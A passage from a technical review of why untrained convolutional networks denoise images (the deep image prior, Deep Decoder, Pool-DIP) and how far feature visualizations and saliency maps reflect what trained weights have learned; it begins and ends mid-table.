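| 100 | about 1 | 0.634 |
| 1,000 | about 1 | about 1 |

Suppose an image has 100 patterns, 10 with λ = 0.9 and 90 with λ = 0.01, and we add noise with one unit of energy in each. After 10 steps, the output contains about 10.8 of the 100 units of noise. If the photograph consists entirely of the 10 fast patterns, the output also contains almost all of the photograph by then. After 1,000 steps, the output contains nearly all the noise. If the photograph also has detail in the slow patterns, the output contains less than a tenth of that detail after 10 steps.

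Heckel and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators*, proved that a real, though very simple, generator behaves in this way. It has one hidden layer, one fixed smoothing filter and a ReLU. Its patterns are waves, and their eigenvalues depend only on the fixed filter. A wide smoothing filter gives a few low-frequency waves large eigenvalues and leaves the rest close to zero. If the clean signal consists of the p lowest of n waves, and plain gradient descent stops at the right step, the remaining error is at most about

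ς · √(2p/n)

where ς is the overall size of the noise. With p = 10 and n = 100, this is 45% of the noise.

The theorem applies only to networks far wider than anyone uses. The number of channels must exceed a constant times n/ε⁸, where ε is an additional error that the bound allows. For ε = 0.1, 1/ε⁸ is a hundred million. Photographs also have edges, which no small set of low-frequency waves reproduces exactly. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi therefore examined a four-layer network with 64 channels numerically. Its fastest patterns resembled low-frequency waves and changed little over 3,500 steps, but its slowest ones did not resemble high-frequency waves. In a similar test, Alkhouri and colleagues denoised a square wave with a three-layer network, and its scores closely followed the predictions of the tangent kernel. The largest eigenvalue in that network was more than 4,000 times the smallest.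 With 15 hidden layers the ratio exceeded ten billion, so some patterns would practically never appear.

### Random networks before any fitting

Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior* that the images a network produces with random weights, before any fitting, approach samples from a Gaussian process as the number of channels grows. In a Gaussian process, the values at any set of pixels follow a joint bell curve determined by the average value and the correlation between each pair of pixels. For the networks covered by their theorem, this correlation depends only on the distance between the two pixels.

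Cheng and colleagues also derived a rule for how a layer changes the correlation. If two pixels have correlation cos θ before a convolution and ReLU, their correlation afterward is

(sin θ + (π − θ) · cos θ) / π

In random noise, any two pixels have a correlation of 0, so θ is a right angle. One layer raises the correlation to 1/π, or 0.32, a second to 0.49 and a third to 0.60. These values are the same for neighboring pixels as for pixels at opposite corners, so the output is a uniform gray with independent noise on top rather than a smooth image. Sharing a filter across positions doesn't make the output smoother, because the filter's random weights are independent of one another.

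Smoothness has to come from somewhere else, and upsampling is one source. With nearest-neighbor upsampling, for instance, the four pixels in a 2×2 block start out identical. Cheng and colleagues found that in an hourglass-shaped network fed with pure noise, upsampling produced correlations over longer distances. Blurring the noise before it enters the network had a similar effect. (Ordinary upsampling does not quite satisfy their theorem, since its correlations also depend on where pixels fall within a block.)

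A Gaussian process can restore images without a network. To remove noise, it multiplies each pattern in the image by s/(s + σ²), where s is how much the pattern typically varies in samples from the process and σ² is the variance of the noise. A pattern with s = 9σ² keeps 90% of its strength, and one with s = σ²/9 keeps 10%. On a 64×64 picture with missing pixels, the network's score approached that of the matching Gaussian process as the number of channels rose from 16 to 512. Cheng and colleagues did not establish whether this holds for deeper networks. The Gaussian process is impractical for large pictures, since a 500×500 image needs 233 gigabytes of memory.

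They also tried a method that makes early stopping unnecessary. It adds random noise to every weight update, so the weights keep moving among settings that fit the picture about equally well, and it averages the outputs along the way. On the nine standard color images, this scored 30.81 dB, compared with 30.33 dB for the best version with early stopping. The error against the noisy picture leveled off near the noise level instead of falling to zero. A good restoration therefore doesn't require stopping at a particular moment, as long as something else keeps the network from reproducing the noise.

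### Fixed upsampling

Upsampling by a factor of two is equivalent to inserting a zero between neighboring values and then sliding a smoothing filter over the result. For example, the row 2, 4, 6 becomes 2, 0, 4, 0, 6. The bilinear filter (½, 1, ½) then replaces the first zero with ½×2 + ½×4 = 3 and the second with 5, which gives 2, 3, 4, 5, 6.

The filter is needed to remove the high frequencies that inserting zeros creates. A uniform row 3, 3, 3 becomes 3, 0, 3, 0, 3, which alternates as fast as a row of pixels can. Liu and colleagues show that, in general, zero insertion keeps the original spectrum in the lower half of the frequency range and adds a mirrored copy in the upper half. For the uniform row, the bilinear filter removes the alternation completely, since ½×3 + ½×3 = 3. The learned filter of a transposed convolution may leave much of the mirrored copy.

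To separate the effect of upsampling from that of convolution, Liu and colleagues took a network of six convolutional layers with upsampling in between and replaced all the 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, so that only the upsampling could connect neighboring pixels. The network still removed noise. When they also removed the upsampling, denoising became much worse, and making the network smaller did not fix this. Learned 3×3 filters without upsampling removed some noise, but only with early stopping, and adding layers made the noise appear sooner. Combining upsampling with learned 3×3 filters gave the best scores.

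Heckel and Soltanolkotabi separated the effects of smoothing and enlarging by fitting four kinds of five-layer generator to a standard MRI test image and to pure noise. Two kinds used a fixed smoothing filter and learned only how to combine channels, and one of these never enlarged its feature maps. With both, plain gradient descent needed less than a tenth as many steps to fit the image as to fit the noise. The other two kinds learned their spatial filters. They also fitted the image faster than the noise, but by a smaller margin, which almost vanished when the network had 16 times as many weights as the image had pixels. So the fixed smoothing appears to matter and the enlarging does not.

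The result for learned filters may also explain why widening the convolutional network in Chakrabarty and Maji's two-wave experiment weakened its tendency to reproduce the slow wave first. With 1,280 channels per layer, the network generally reproduced the fast wave first.

The strength of the smoothing affects both the quality of the result and the time available for stopping. Liu and colleagues built upsampling filters that suppress the unwanted high frequencies to different degrees. On finely textured pictures, the best result came after 2,424 steps with nearest-neighbor upsampling and after 4,957 with the strongest filter. The strongest filter didn't need early stopping, but it blurred the pictures and scored worst. They also tested a transformer, a network that compares patches with one another instead of using convolution, by replacing its learned upsampling layers with bilinear upsampling.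 The example pictures from this network were consistent with the results for convolutional networks.

The same reasoning explains part of the effect of depth and skip connections. Each additional level of an hourglass network adds another round of smoothing, so deeper networks blur fine detail more. Skip connections let information bypass some of these rounds, which makes a deep network act like a shallower one. That may be why skip connections ruined the results when filling large holes but helped with most microscope images.

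If smoothing sets the bias, a designer could adjust it. Shi, Mettes and colleagues (2021) did this in *On Measuring and Controlling the Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior* with two replacement layers. One is a convolution that limits how sharply its output can change with its input. The other upsamples with a Gaussian filter of adjustable width. They aimed to keep the quality from falling late in the fitting and to reach a good result sooner.

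### The Deep Decoder

*Deep Decoder* (2018), by Reinhard Heckel and Paul Hand, describes a generator with no learned spatial filters. Each layer forms weighted sums of the channels at every pixel, doubles the size of the maps by bilinear upsampling, applies a ReLU and normalizes each channel.

With five layers and 128 channels, the network has only 82,304 weights (5×128² for the layers plus 3×128 for the three output colors), about a tenth as many as there are numbers in a 512×512 color image. It therefore can't reproduce arbitrary noise, however long the fitting runs. It can reproduce photographs rather well, about as compactly as the standard method of keeping only the largest wavelet coefficients. Wavelets do better at larger file sizes, since with enough coefficients they reproduce any image exactly.

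Heckel and Soltanolkotabi compared this small network with a wider version and the deep image prior on 100 ImageNet photographs. The small network scored 27.84 dB after 3,000 steps without early stopping. The wider version, which has 512 channels and enough weights to fit noise, scored 28.08 dB with early stopping. The deep image prior scored 25.76 dB. But this test was unusual because every color channel had identical noise. On the nine standard color images, Liu and colleagues found that the deep image prior scored higher than the Deep Decoder after 3,000 steps, with 30.10 dB against 28.45 dB.

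The Deep Decoder shows that fixed smoothing and learned combinations of channels are enough for useful denoising. It scores lower than the larger network on the standard images, which suggests that the larger network's other parts also help.

### The optimizer

The deep image prior keeps many edges sharp, so a fixed preference for low frequencies can't fully explain it. Such a preference would act like a blur, which removes noise but also softens edges. *The Neural Tangent Link Between CNN Denoisers and Non-Local Filters* (Tachella, Tang and Davies, 2020) traces this difference to the optimizer.

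They first worked out the tangent kernel of a very wide convolutional network with one hidden layer. For pixels i and j, its entry is

‖x<sub>i</sub>‖ · ‖x<sub>j</sub>‖ · (sin φ + (π − φ) · cos φ) / π

where x<sub>i</sub> and x<sub>j</sub> are the patches of the network's input around the two pixels, and φ is the angle between them when each patch is treated as a list of numbers. For patches of length 1, the entry is 1 if they are identical, 0.32 if they are perpendicular and 0 if they are opposite. Fitting with plain gradient descent thus averages pixels whose surroundings look alike, even when they are far apart. Non-local means works in much the same way.

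This comparison is useful only if the input contains the picture. Tachella and colleagues tried two inputs, the noisy photograph and the random noise that Ulyanov and colleagues had used. Patches of random noise are all about equally different from one another, so the kernel has almost the same value for every pair of pixels. A uniform gray image then has an eigenvalue of about 0.25, while every other pattern has the same eigenvalue, 0.75 divided by the number of pixels. Fine noise and broad shapes therefore appear at the same rate, and no stopping point can separate them. Upsampling layers turn the kernel into a crude blur, which still doesn't depend on the picture.

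The experiments tested the theory on the nine standard color images with noise of standard deviation 25. The autoencoder is the U-Net without its skip connections. The table gives the best PSNR reached during each fit.

| Network | Input | Adam | Plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | Random noise | 19.6 dB | 15.2 dB |
| One hidden layer | Noisy photograph | 27.4 dB | 27.5 dB |
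| U-Net | Random noise | 28.3 dB | 16.5 dB |
| U-Net | Noisy photograph | 28.1 dB | 27.1 dB |
| Autoencoder | Random noise | 29.2 dB | 15.0 dB |
| Autoencoder | Noisy photograph | 29.3 dB | 26.8 dB |

With random noise as input, the same autoencoder scored 29.2 dB when trained with Adam and 15.0 dB with plain gradient descent. A fixed low-pass filter therefore can't fully explain the prior.

Tachella and colleagues explain the gap by how far the weights move. Adam scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so weights with small gradients still change noticeably. In a wide network trained by plain gradient descent, the hidden layers hardly change, so the kernel keeps its initial form. With Adam they change enough to alter the kernel, which comes to reflect similarities between patches of the target picture. After 500 steps, the hidden layers showed structure from the picture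 with Adam, even when the input was noise, but none with plain gradient descent.

The 15.0 dB result probably exaggerates the weakness of plain gradient descent. The noisy photograph itself scores about 20.2 dB, so a network that reproduced it would have done better. The gradient descent fits evidently stopped long before reproducing the photograph, once the score no longer improved. Tachella and colleagues also subtracted the network's random initial output only when the photograph was the input. In the other fits, what remained of that output could have lowered the scores.

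Adam isn't always better. On a picture of a baboon, whose fur resembles noise, the one-layer network's fixed patch-comparison filter gave the best result. Tachella and colleagues calculated this filter without fitting any network. It averaged 28.3 dB on the nine images and took about 3 seconds per image, compared with 806 seconds for the autoencoder.

### Replacing learned filters with pooling

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Pooling-Based Context Modeling for Convolution-Free Deep Image Prior*, suggest that the Deep Decoder's fixed upsampling lacks a way to restore local contrast, which need not involve learned spatial filters. Their network, Pool-DIP, is an hourglass with 1×1 filters and fixed upsampling. Each block also averages each feature map over 3×3 and 5×5 windows and subtracts the averages from the original map. Learned multipliers weight the two window sizes, and a 1×1 convolution combines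 the channels. The network also receives a fixed code for each pixel's position.

Subtracting a 3×3 average is the same as applying a fixed filter with 8/9 in the center and −1/9 in the eight surrounding positions. "Convolution-free" therefore means the network has no learned spatial filters. As in the ImageNet networks built from random filters, training adjusts only how the network combines fixed filters. Subtracting the average also sharpens edges that upsampling has blurred.

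| Network | Weights | Best score during the fit | Score at a fixed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep image prior | 2.30 million | 30.21 dB | 29.59 dB (3,000 steps) |
| Deep Decoder | 0.10 million | 28.73 dB | 27.67 dB (3,000 steps) |
| ConvDecoder | 0.89 million | 30.03 dB | 26.80 dB (3,000 steps) |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.34 million on average | 30.48 dB | 29.97 dB (3,000 steps) |
| Pool-DIP | 0.23 million | 30.55 dB | 29.81 dB (1,000 steps) |

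These scores are for the nine standard color images. Pool-DIP beat the deep image prior at its best step with a tenth of the weights. But finding the best step requires the clean picture, so the last column is closer to what a user would get. In that column, Pool-DIP's advantage shrinks to 0.22 dB, and Kim and Lee gave it a different number of steps because it converges faster. Liu and colleagues' method, which picks a small hourglass network for each picture, did slightly better at its fixed step. It uses classifiers trained on the textures of other pictures, so it has learned a little from a dataset.

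The table also isolates the effect of learned spatial filters, because ConvDecoder is roughly a Deep Decoder with 3×3 filters instead of 1×1. The larger filters first help the network reproduce the image, raising the best score by 1.3 dB, but later help it reproduce the noise. By step 3,000 the score had fallen 3.2 dB from its peak, compared with 1.1 dB for the Deep Decoder.

Without its pooling module, Pool-DIP scored 28.25 dB. Using the module only in the second half of the hourglass, where upsampling happens, brought the score back to 30.46 dB. This supports the idea that the module repairs blurring. In 4× super-resolution, Pool-DIP and the deep image prior scored nearly the same, at 25.19 and 25.09 dB.

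Kim and Lee also proved that a simplified version of their network, with one block and k channels, can't fit noise well. If it enlarges a map from d₀ to d₁ pixels, then with high probability it leaves at least a fraction

1 − 20 · k² · ln(d₀) / d₁

of the noise energy unfitted. The proof requires k² · ln(d₀)/d₁ to be at most 1/32. For a 512×512 output enlarged from 256×256, this limits k to 27 channels, fewer than these networks typically have. The theorem supports the general point that few weights mean little noise, but it doesn't predict how practical networks behave.

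### Which parts are necessary

The networks that successfully produce the deep image prior all have some mechanism that ties the values of nearby pixels together. Convolution, smoothing and smooth functions of position can all provide it, while fully connected layers applied to the whole image at once do not. Learned spatial filters are not necessary, and neither is random input, since a noisy photograph works as well when the network is trained with Adam. Fixed upsampling is not strictly necessary either, because the network that takes pixel coordinates has none.

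Something also has to prevent the network from reproducing the noise. Early stopping, using few weights, and averaging over noisy updates each do this, with different drawbacks. Fixed upsampling, 1×1 filters and one of these methods are enough for denoising, but on the standard color images the results are 1.5 to 2 dB below those of the best untrained networks. Learned filters or pooling recover most of that difference. Adam is necessary only when the input contains no information about the image.

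Explanations differ most on what produces sharp edges. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi derive denoising from a fixed set of patterns, while Tachella and colleagues argue that the patterns must adapt to the image. The two explanations are compatible if the low-frequency bias delays the fitting of noise and the adaptation preserves edges, but no theory yet covers both in a deep network trained with Adam. Arridge and colleagues still describe the bias that comes from depth, activation functions and upsampling as poorly understood.

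Alkhouri and colleagues review another explanation, that a network with too many weights favors low-rank images, in which every row is a mixture of a few basic rows. The proof covers an image written as a matrix U multiplied by its own transpose, with starting values close to zero and no nonlinearity. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi found that their generator fitted a one-pixel checkerboard as slowly as noise. Low-frequency bias predicts this, but a preference for low rank should make the checkerboard easy to fit, since it has only two distinct rows.

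Researchers also disagree about how much the number of weights matters. Liu and colleagues found that ConvDecoder resisted noise better than the Deep Decoder, despite having about nine times as many weights. Kim and Lee found that ConvDecoder was more prone to fitting noise than the Deep Decoder. On the same nine images, after 3,000 steps, ConvDecoder scored 28.51 dB in Liu and colleagues' tests and 26.80 dB in Kim and Lee's. Since two implementations of the same network differed by 1.7 dB, differences of a few tenths of a decibel between architectures are weak evidence about their causes.

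## How much of a feature visualization comes from the trained weights

When the deep image prior fills a large hole in a photograph, the result depends on the architecture. Similarly, the pictures researchers make to study trained networks may owe much of their appearance to the method that produced them, even though they look like evidence of what a unit has learned.

Feature visualization searches for an image that makes a chosen unit respond strongly. The program starts from random pixels and uses backpropagation to calculate how each pixel affects the unit's response. It then changes all the pixels slightly to raise the response, and repeats. If a(x) is the response to image x and ε is a small step size, each step is

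x ← x + ε · ∂a/∂x

Feature visualization keeps the network's weights fixed and looks for an input that strongly activates a target, which can be one unit, a whole feature map or the output for a category such as "candle". For a single layer of random filters with square pooling, Saxe and colleagues derived the optimal input mathematically and found that it was a sinusoid. In a deep network, a program has to search for the input.

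Photographs that strongly activate a unit are an alternative to feature visualization, but they can leave unclear which part of the image the unit responds to. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a unit that responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, which does not show whether the grass matters. If an image built from scratch for that unit also contains grass, the grass probably matters.

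### Why the plain search produces noise

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) report that the plain search usually produces an image full of noise and meaningless high-frequency patterns, even though the unit responds strongly to it. They attribute part of the problem to strided convolutions and pooling, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, the pixel changes that backpropagation calculates.

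A stride can make backpropagation change some pixels more than others. Suppose a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time. It covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so pixels 3 and 5 lie under two filter positions and pixel 4 under only one. Backpropagation adds up the contributions from every position that covers a pixel, so pixels 3 and 5 tend to receive larger changes than pixel 4. In two dimensions, a pixel lies under one, two or four positions. This unevenness comes from the architecture, so it is also present with random weights. A generator that enlarges its feature maps with transposed convolutions adds up overlapping contributions in the same way, so its output can show a checkerboard before any training.

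Trained weights also contribute to the noise. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) notes that the plain search does give meaningful pictures for networks trained on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to mislead the network. One possible reason is that ordinary networks rely on features that people cannot see.

### Three ways to get a legible picture

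Olah and colleagues group the remedies for noise and checkerboard patterns by how they restrict the image. Some programs subtract a penalty for differences between neighboring pixels, or blur the image at every step. This removes noise but also weakens real edges. Others shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step. A checkerboard that lines up with the stride at one position no longer does when the image moves by a pixel, so it builds up little over many steps.

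Having the program adjust the strengths of the waves that make up the image, instead of its pixels, also helps. The waves are scaled to match the power spectrum of photographs, in which finer waves are weaker. Suppose the scale is 1 for a wave with one cycle and 0.1 for a wave with ten. With the same gradient, a plain step changes the finer wave's setting by a tenth as much, and the scale then shrinks the effect on the image by another factor of ten, so the finer wave grows 100 times more slowly. With Adam, which evens out step sizes, the factor is closer to ten. The program can still produce any image, but it reaches smooth ones sooner, much as the deep image prior does. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether this representation only speeds up the search or also changes where it ends.

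For most of their pictures, they combined the wave representation with random shifts of up to 16 pixels, rescaling of up to 5% and rotations of up to 5 degrees, and ran 2,560 steps.

The small random filter (1.2, −0.8, −0.3) from the analysis of pooled filters shows how much a penalty can matter. Its total squared response to a wave depends on how many cycles the wave makes across eight pixels. The penalty here is a weight λ times the sum of squared differences between neighboring pixels, which is 0, 0.59, 2, 3.41 and 4 for waves with zero to four cycles. Each entry in the table is the response minus the penalty:

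| λ | 0 cycles | 1 cycle | 2 cycles | 3 cycles | 4 cycles | Best image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.15 | 2.89 | 3.19 | 2.89 | 3 cycles |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.89 | −0.23 | −1.11 | 2 cycles |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.27 | −0.11 | −1.93 | −3.11 | 1 cycle |
| 2 | 0.01 | −0.02 | −1.11 | −3.64 | −5.11 | Uniform |

The same filter yields fine stripes, broad stripes or a blank patch, depending on one number that the researcher chooses.

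A feature visualization can reflect the unit's weights, the architecture, the penalty or image representation, and the starting image. Separating their effects requires changing one factor while holding the others fixed.

### One unit under several priors

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, compare seven published methods on the same output units of CaffeNet, a near copy of AlexNet, so the differences between the images come from the methods. For the bell pepper unit, several simple penalties produce pieces of pepper scattered across the image, while other methods come closer to a single object. The pieces might be scattered because the network learned only a pepper's shiny green skin and not its shape, or because adding another patch of skin is easier than arranging a whole pepper when a program changes pixels one by one.

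Nguyen and colleagues (2016) used a much stronger prior: a generator already trained to turn the responses of one CaffeNet layer back into realistic photographs. Their method adjusts the generator's 4,096 input values, so it can reach only images the generator can produce. The resulting pictures were far more lifelike. But when they used generators trained on convolutional layers instead of fully connected ones, the pictures mostly contained repeated fragments. Whether a whole object appeared therefore depended on the generator, even though the classifier had not changed.

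The generator also produced less realistic images for GoogLeNet than for CaffeNet, and the least realistic for a 50-layer ResNet, although the ResNet was the most accurate classifier of the three. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the generator suits the architecture it was trained on, or that gradients pass poorly through deeper networks. They also found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognizable the image was, and they chose their settings by which images looked best.

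The 2019 survey reports that searches starting from different images of random noise often end in similar pictures. Starting from the average of a group of training photographs has a larger effect and can bring out a different kind of image that the same unit responds to.

### Different weights under one method

To find out what the weights contribute, Nguyen and colleagues kept their generator and trained new classifiers. Each learned 1,000 categories of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1,000 categories of altered ones. For one classifier, they altered the photographs by cutting them into quarters and rearranging the quarters at random. For the others, they swapped the color channels or blurred the photographs. Visualizations of units trained on ordinary photographs mostly showed coherent objects in natural colors, while those of units trained on altered photographs showed cut-up objects,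 swapped colors or washed-out detail.

The generator had learned only from ordinary photographs, so those changes must have come from the classifiers' weights. Other aspects of the pictures may have come from the generator. For example, it drew human and animal faces badly, so a poor picture of a face is weak evidence about the unit.

A further experiment explained why some units produced blobs of texture or partial objects. Nguyen and colleagues took five categories with this problem, including school bus and tabby cat, and moved the photographs that showed a standard view of the whole object into separate new categories. After retraining, the units for the new categories produced whole objects, such as a bus with wheels and windows. Only 2% of the original school bus photographs showed the standard view, compared with 49% for the brambling, a bird whose unit had produced good pictures from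 the start.

Punjabi and Katsaggelos (2017), in *Visualization of Feature Evolution During Convolutional Neural Network Training*, visualized the features of a VGG-16 network as it trained on 5,200 photographs to distinguish tree frogs, flamingos, hamburgers and pool tables. They constrained the images only by clipping extreme pixel values and applying a small smoothing filter every four steps. After one pass through the training set, the network was 60% accurate and the images were uninformative. After four passes, it was 83% accurate, and the images showed green lines for the frog, pink shapes for the flamingo and a strong horizontal line for the pool table. At 93% accuracy, they were more complex but still did not look much like the objects. The same method applied to a VGG trained on all of ImageNet produced frog eyes, flamingo necks and pool balls.

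Both cases used the same method and, apart from the size of the output layer, the same architecture, so the clearer objects came from the weights. A network may not need to detect frog eyes to distinguish four categories, since color and a few lines are nearly enough. How recognizable the visualizations are therefore depends on what the network had to learn, and even an accurate network can have unrecognizable visualizations.

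*Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (2024) compares an ordinary ResNet-18 with a version whose spatial filters are fixed in advance, so that training adjusts only the other weights. Feature visualizations from both networks showed petals and leaves after training on flowers, and more varied shapes, including rectangles, after training on Caltech-101. The training images therefore affected the visualizations even when the spatial filters were fixed.

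### Visualizations of untrained networks

Some properties of a feature visualization should appear whatever the weights are. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows every feature map in the middle layers of a trained GoogLeNet, and the images from the earliest of those layers are small repeated textures. The textures repeat because one filter applies at every position and the program raises the response of the whole map, so it fills the image with copies of the small patch that produces the strongest response. A random filter in the same place would also give a tiled texture, though with a different tile.

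In trained networks, the patterns become more specific with depth. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* lists curves, circles, spirals and triangles among the features of the trained GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), along with detectors for eyes and very small heads.

Yet Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, obtained face-like pictures from the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights. They found units that responded more strongly to photographs of faces than to other images, then searched for each unit's preferred image in two ways. The first method summed 2,500 images of bright and dark blobs, weighting each by the unit's response, then repeated the process 100 times, adding new blobs to the latest result. The second used a generator trained on ImageNet and kept the images that raised the response.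 Both gave face-like arrangements for face-selective units and flower-like ones for flower-selective units.

The generator had learned from photographs, so its pictures alone would be weak evidence. The blob method used no photographs, but it builds smooth images by design, and Baek and colleagues had used face photographs to choose the units. With tens of thousands of units in the layer, some will prefer a roughly face-like arrangement of light and dark by chance. The pictures accurately show what these untrained units prefer, so a recognizable visualization is not by itself evidence of learning. A visualization of a trained unit needs to be compared with visualizations of untrained units selected in the same way.

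Replacing trained weights with random ones can also expose the effect of the starting image. A test in *Feature Accentuation* (2024) started from a photograph of a junco, a small bird, and changed it to raise its score for a chosen category. With trained weights, the photograph came to look more like the chosen bird. As the experimenters randomized more layers, beginning at the output, it drifted toward apparently random targets. Eventually it stopped changing, because the penalty outweighed the unit's response. The result was still a clear photograph of a bird only because the search had started from one.

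### Inverting AlexNet with three priors

Researchers also study trained networks by rebuilding a photograph from one layer's responses, as in the reconstruction experiments with random VGG. Many images may match the responses, and most look like noise, so a prior is needed to select a natural-looking one, called a natural pre-image. Ulyanov and colleagues rebuilt images from each of AlexNet's eight layers, using their untrained generator as the prior. They compared it with a total variation penalty and with a network trained on other photographs to turn AlexNet's responses back into images.

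The untrained generator produced much clearer images than total variation, especially at the first two fully connected layers, where total variation still gave noisy images. The trained inverter tended to produce an average-looking image, and Ulyanov and colleagues judged their own results more informative. They showed example images but reported no scores. They also argued that an untrained prior isn't biased toward any particular set of training photographs.

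Total variation still has a bias of its own. Suppose a layer records only the sum of two pixels, and the sum is 10. Minimizing total variation gives (5, 5), because it penalizes differences between neighboring pixels. If the inverter's training photographs with that sum were (8, 2) and (4, 6) in equal numbers, an inverter that minimizes squared error returns their average, (6, 4). Another prior might give (9, 1). All three match the recorded sum, and the layer contains no information about which is right, so the differences between them come entirely from the priors.

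The clearest pre-image of an AlexNet layer does not necessarily reveal the most about the network, because its sharp detail could come from the layer or from the generator. One image is not enough to tell which. Comparing several pre-images of the same layer is a better test, since the layer's responses probably fix only the properties that the images share. Clarity is not evidence of learning either, because *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* found that random networks often allow more accurate reconstruction than trained ones.

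### Pictures that do not match a unit's behavior

Even when a picture does come from the weights, it may misrepresent how the unit responds to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks to show this, starting from Inception-V1 and a unit F that responds to feathers. They aimed to create a new unit, A, that would respond to photographs exactly as F does but whose visualization would show a donut.

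The circuit uses a donut unit D and a small added classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With a large constant k, one way to write it is

B = ReLU(D − kE)
C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))
A = B + C

With k = 100, a photograph of feathers with D = 0.5, F = 8 and E = 1 gives B = 0 and C = 8, so A equals F. A synthetic image with D = 6, F = 0.2 and E = 0 gives B = 6 and C = 0, so A equals D. The search begins with noise, which E classifies as synthetic, so every step raises the donut response. Geirhos and colleagues applied the circuit to every output unit and could make the visualizations show arbitrary images, including the Mona Lisa. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

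They also changed the visualizations without using the classifier. They added filters to one layer of a ResNet-50, and these filters did not respond to any training image. Visualizations usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do, and this was enough to activate the added filters. All 512 units in the layer then had nearly identical visualizations, and accuracy did not change.

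These pictures come from the network's weights, but not from the ones it uses to process photographs. Someone would have to insert such a circuit on purpose, so it matters mainly when an outside auditor relies on visualizations from a developer's model. To see whether ordinary networks have a milder form of the problem, Geirhos and colleagues compared how an unmodified Inception-V1 processes photographs and visualizations of the same category. For each layer, they calculated the correlation between the responses to two images, then rescaled it so that 1 is typical of two photographs from the same category and 0 is typical of two from different categories. If the original correlations for those pairs were 0.5 and 0.3, for instance, a correlation of 0.32 between a cat photograph and a cat visualization would score 0.1.

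The score was close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Where it was close to zero, a visualization and a photograph of a cat produced responses about as similar as photographs of a cat and a pizza did. Geirhos and colleagues accept that low-level features may differ, but they argue that layers known for detecting object parts should respond similarly to visualizations and photographs. They tested only output units in one network, using the method of Olah and colleagues, so the result does not show how well visualizations describe units in the middle layers.

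Their theoretical result concerns what anyone could deduce about a unit from a perfect visualization, meaning the images that give its highest and lowest responses, along with both values. For example, consider two units that each compute a weighted sum of two pixels with values between 0 and 1. The first uses weights 0.9 and 0.1, and the second uses 0.1 and 0.9. Both respond most to (1, 1), with a response of 1, and least to (0, 0), with a response of 0, so their visualizations are identical. But for the image (1, 0), the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

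Geirhos and colleagues proved that for neural networks in general, including trained ones, no method of predicting the response to a new image from the two extremes can guarantee a better prediction than always guessing the midpoint of the range. No method can even guarantee a correct answer about whether the response is closer to the highest or the lowest. Among the classes of function they studied, full prediction was possible only for constant functions and for straight-line functions of one variable. The theorem covers the worst case, so it does not imply that visualizations usually mislead. In practice, researchers also look at more than two images and know something about the networks they study.

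### Checking a visualization against other evidence

Olah and colleagues interpreted units using several generated images and photographs, and never proposed relying on a single picture. One of their visualizations seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. When they generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur texture. Photographs that activated the unit broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a color and texture like dog fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, which would have been easy to miss in a single picture.

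Nguyen and colleagues compared their synthetic images for hidden units in a scene-classifying network with results from another method, which covers parts of real photographs to find the region that activates a unit. The two methods usually identified the same feature. Occasionally the synthetic images showed more, for example that a unit for television screens also responded to people on television. Because the methods make different errors, their agreement is stronger evidence of what a unit detects than a convincing picture.

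Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always combining it with photographs from a dataset. They add that this is not a complete safeguard, because other researchers have shown how to manipulate a network so that its most activating photographs are also misleading.

A unit's weights can be used to check its feature visualization without optimizing another image. If the visualization shows a small circle, the unit's strongest positive connections should come from curve detectors, at positions that form a ring. This check works best in early layers, where a unit's inputs are simple enough to identify, and its reliability depends on identifying them correctly.

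## Saliency maps after the weights are randomized

A saliency map is a heat map meant to show which pixels of an existing image matter for one of a network's scores, such as its score for "junco". Feature visualization instead builds a new image for a unit.

The simplest saliency map is the gradient ∂S/∂x of the score S with respect to the image x. For each pixel, backpropagation calculates how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. The result is usually speckled and hard to read.

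Guided backpropagation gives cleaner pictures than the plain gradient by changing the backward pass at each ReLU. The plain gradient passes through a ReLU only where the unit's input was positive. Guided backpropagation also discards negative signals. Suppose three units had inputs of 3, −2 and 1, and the signals coming back from the layer above are 0.5, 0.8 and −0.4. The plain gradient passes 0.5, 0 and −0.4 to the layer below, while guided backpropagation passes 0.5, 0 and 0.

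### Randomizing a trained network

If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, randomizing the network's weights should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using Inception v3 trained on ImageNet and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They randomized the weights layer by layer, from the output layer down to the first, and recomputed the map after each step. In a second version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others trained.

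They measured the similarity of the maps in three ways. SSIM compares the maps window by window. The second measure is the correlation between their histograms of gradients, which summarize edge directions. The third, Spearman rank correlation, compares the order of the pixels when sorted by value, so 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They calculated it both with and without the signs of the values.

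| Method | Calculation | After randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂S/∂x | Changed |
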